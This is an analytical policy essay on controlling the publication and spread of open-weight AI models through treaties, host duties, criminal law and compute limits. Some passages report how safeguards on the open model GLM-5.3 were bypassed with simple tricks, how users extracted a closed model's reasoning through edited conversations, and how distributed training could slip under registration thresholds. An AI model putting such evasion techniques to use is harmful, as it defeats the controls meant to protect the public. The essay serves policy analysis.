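Suppose Country A has promised to prevent publication of a certain kind of model, then learns that a company there published one three months ago. It can prosecute the company and order websites on its territory to delete the files. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state in breach must also restore the earlier situation, unless that is materially impossible. It is impossible here, so Country A would owe compensation to states that could prove a loss. Although the model would be just as public, Country A would probably owe nothing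 if it had enforced a good law and the company had deceived competent inspectors.

The wording of the promise also matters. If Country A had promised to keep such models unavailable, it would remain in breach for as long as copies circulated, with no way to comply. Drafters could instead ban publication and add duties that a government can still carry out afterwards, such as immediately warning other states and telling them what the model can do. After Chernobyl, states accepted a similar duty to warn of nuclear accidents.

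### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. AISI tests hacking skills, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests both hacking and general ability.

| Open-weight model | What the evaluator tested | Evaluator | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
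| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | General ability | Raschka | 130 days at release |
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General ability | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | General ability | Raschka | 175 days at release |

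AISI's results suggest that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed in hacking. Raschka's show no steady trend in general ability, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024. All these figures leave out stronger models that companies have not released.

The evidence on how dangerous open-weight models are is mixed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when American and British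 government testers tried Kimi K3 in July, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

A gap of a few months between closed and open models leaves governments little time to write a rule. Even the EU's quick amendment on sexual images took about eight months. If governments start legislating only after a closed model shows a dangerous ability, an open model may have the same ability before the law takes effect.

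### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026, The Record) reports their finding that start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They compare the models to the Chinese telephone equipment that Congress paid to replace.

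Their main examples are Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one built into a larger system could take six months. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

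The comparison with telephone equipment is only partly convincing. DoorDash's six months is a long time for one component, but it suggests a company that knows which models it uses could replace them faster than a network could replace its towers. Finding the models is harder. The committees note that someone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where it came from. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so officials have no sales or payment records to trace, and export licensing and banking rules both depend on such records.

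The chairs want Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help enforce any ban on a published model, because companies would have to find out what they were running. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), but it was unclear whether it would do so.

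The report is about dependence on a rival country, and many of its proposals would apply to a harmless Chinese model but not to a dangerous American one. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. A red line would need to apply to models from every country, and China would be unlikely to accept one that did not.

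### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can acquire some of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors. The House committees say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on abilities extracted from American models. Nobody has published enough about the Chinese companies' training data to establish how much of it does.

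Developers of closed models can make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, because such edits had helped them extract the model's reasoning. A treaty could also require developers to identify their large customers and look for suspicious patterns, as banks do. But a distiller can spread its questions over thousands of accounts, and each question may look ordinary.

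A company could obey a ban on publishing weights and still pass on a forbidden ability, because other developers can train their models on its model's answers. This training, called distillation, can also let a new model reach the same ability with less compute, so the new model may stay below a compute threshold. Once the original model is open-weight, anyone with enough chips can distil it privately, and the company can't stop them by closing their accounts.

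### Duties before release

The best time to act is before the weights are public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security companies access. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once it was published.

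A law could make such a delay compulsory and let an independent body decide whether the release goes ahead. The testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and fine-tune it themselves, since some users will. They could also check whether missing knowledge is easy to restore. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but someone with a suitable collection of such material could train the model further on it.

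Requiring a licence to publish model weights raises the free-speech objections from the American encryption cases. Those objections are weaker if the rule covers only a few specified dangers and officials have to decide quickly. The harm to research could be a greater problem. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, needs access to the weights. Approved researchers could still study an unpublished model on secure computers, but a student in a country without such an arrangement could not.

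Rules on release would also help companies that sell closed models, by delaying free competitors or keeping them off the market. This is a reason to have a public body do the testing and to apply the same test to closed models. Mozilla's examples of people who depend on open AI include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases by phone. Small, specialised models like these should pass easily or be exempt.

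Governments that want powerful AI of their own are harder to satisfy. The United Arab Emirates' MBZUAI publishes the weights of its models, but its K2 Horizon scored 47 on a general index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), compared with 60 for GLM-5.3. A country that could not download the best models would have to rent them from companies that a foreign government can order to stop, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that American limits on closed models have already increased companies' interest in open ones. A treaty that restricted the publication of weights would be fairer if it guaranteed other countries access to the approved models.

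### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

A host such as Hugging Face can calculate a digital fingerprint for each file and compare it with the fingerprints of forbidden models. This finds only exact copies, because compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its numbers and therefore its fingerprint. DNA sellers have a similar problem when they screen orders for disguised sequences. Hugging Face also shows which model a new one is based on, but an uploader can falsify this information.

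Users can also go to a host in another country, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, or share files directly with one another. Duties on hosts would still slow the spread of a model, since many people will not look beyond a convenient website. But a host facing large fines might remove lawful models to be safe. Since Hugging Face serves the whole world, an American order to remove a model would also take it away from a university in Kenya. Developers and foreign users would need a quick way to appeal.

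Cloud companies are a better point of control for the largest models because few users own enough chips to run them. A company that rents out chips knows who the customer is and how much computing they use, but would have to search private files to learn which model they are running. A company that sells access to a particular model, as NVIDIA does with a trial version of Kimi K3, already knows which model the customer is using. A ban could therefore require companies that sell access to models not to offer forbidden ones and to monitor powerful ones for misuse, while companies that rent out chips would only have to identify large customers.

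Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 already requires companies with revenue above $10 billion over 12 months to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. A public regulator could apply such a review to smaller companies too, but the cost would burden them most and might leave the market to a few large cloud providers.

### Criminal law for individuals

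A treaty can require states to punish people for software, as the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime does. Under Article 6, parties must make it a crime to produce or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the person intends it to be used for hacking. The article excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. States can opt out of part of the article, and neither China nor Russia is a party to the convention.

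If a treaty on AI copied this test, Moonshot's engineers would not be guilty, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has many lawful uses. Someone who fine-tuned it on malware and sold the result to a ransomware gang would be guilty. Someone who removed its safeguards out of curiosity and posted it online would probably not be guilty, even if criminals then used it. A legislature could cover some careless publishers by making it a separate offence to knowingly distribute a model on an official list of banned models. Prosecutors would not have to prove a hostile purpose, but the list would have to be public and open to challenge.

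Existing laws cover some of this conduct. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for creating malware with the help of chatbots. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. It later proposed letting authorised testers check models for this ability without breaking the law.

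Criminal laws that require intent interfere least with speech, research and competition, and they allow other countries to keep using open models. But they also prevent the least harm, because the police must find the offender, who may be in a country that will not cooperate, and by then the model may have spread. These laws would work best alongside duties on large developers, who can be careless without intending any harm.

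### Whether controlling the first training run is enough

States would not need some of these duties if they controlled only the expensive initial training run. None of the people who compressed or fine-tuned GLM-5.3 could have built it from scratch. Few companies can train a leading model, and they need large data centres that inspectors can find. If those companies never built a forbidden model, nobody could publish, modify or distil it. Governments could then supervise far fewer people and leave students and hobbyists alone.

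The recent Chinese releases show that this rule would be too narrow. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model it used for GLM-5.2, and the score on one test of building cyberattacks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On its Kimi website, Moonshot likewise describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after the first run. A regulator that checked only the two base models would have missed both jumps in hacking skill. The rule would also have to cover later training, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does by prohibiting more than 10^23 operations of further training.

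Developers may also be able to train models without a large data centre, although training normally needs fast connections between chips. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In a test with eight groups of chips, it reduced communication by a factor of 500. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect further trained an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using computing power from contributors in many places.

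In 2026 a group called Covenant AI reported training a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the internet. It used about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments, which implies roughly 5 × 10^23 operations. Meta used more than ten times as much computation in 2024 for its Llama 3 model of similar size. Training spread over many sites is therefore well behind training at the largest companies, and it is also less convenient. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 chips for a larger model in late 2025.

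The draft treaty covers chips connected across sites as well as chips in one building, so such a project would need approval. But officials might not notice it. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations in about a week if they lost no efficiency, and each site would be too small to require registration on its own. Inspectors would have to find the project through informants, internet traffic or its efforts to recruit participants.

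The strongest argument against relying on the first run is that training is getting cheaper. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years. Covenant AI has already trained a model over the internet with about that much computation. Chips are also becoming cheaper, and distillation from public models could shorten the time further.

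This estimate is uncertain, because some improvements in training work only for very large models and progress could slow. It also assumes that researchers remain free to publish better methods, which the draft treaty would restrict, with serious harm to science and free speech. Still, controlling the first run could plausibly delay small groups by several years, compared with the few months that now separate open and closed models. Governments could use that time to repair vulnerable software and require DNA sellers to screen their orders. The delay would require both China and the United States to join, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.
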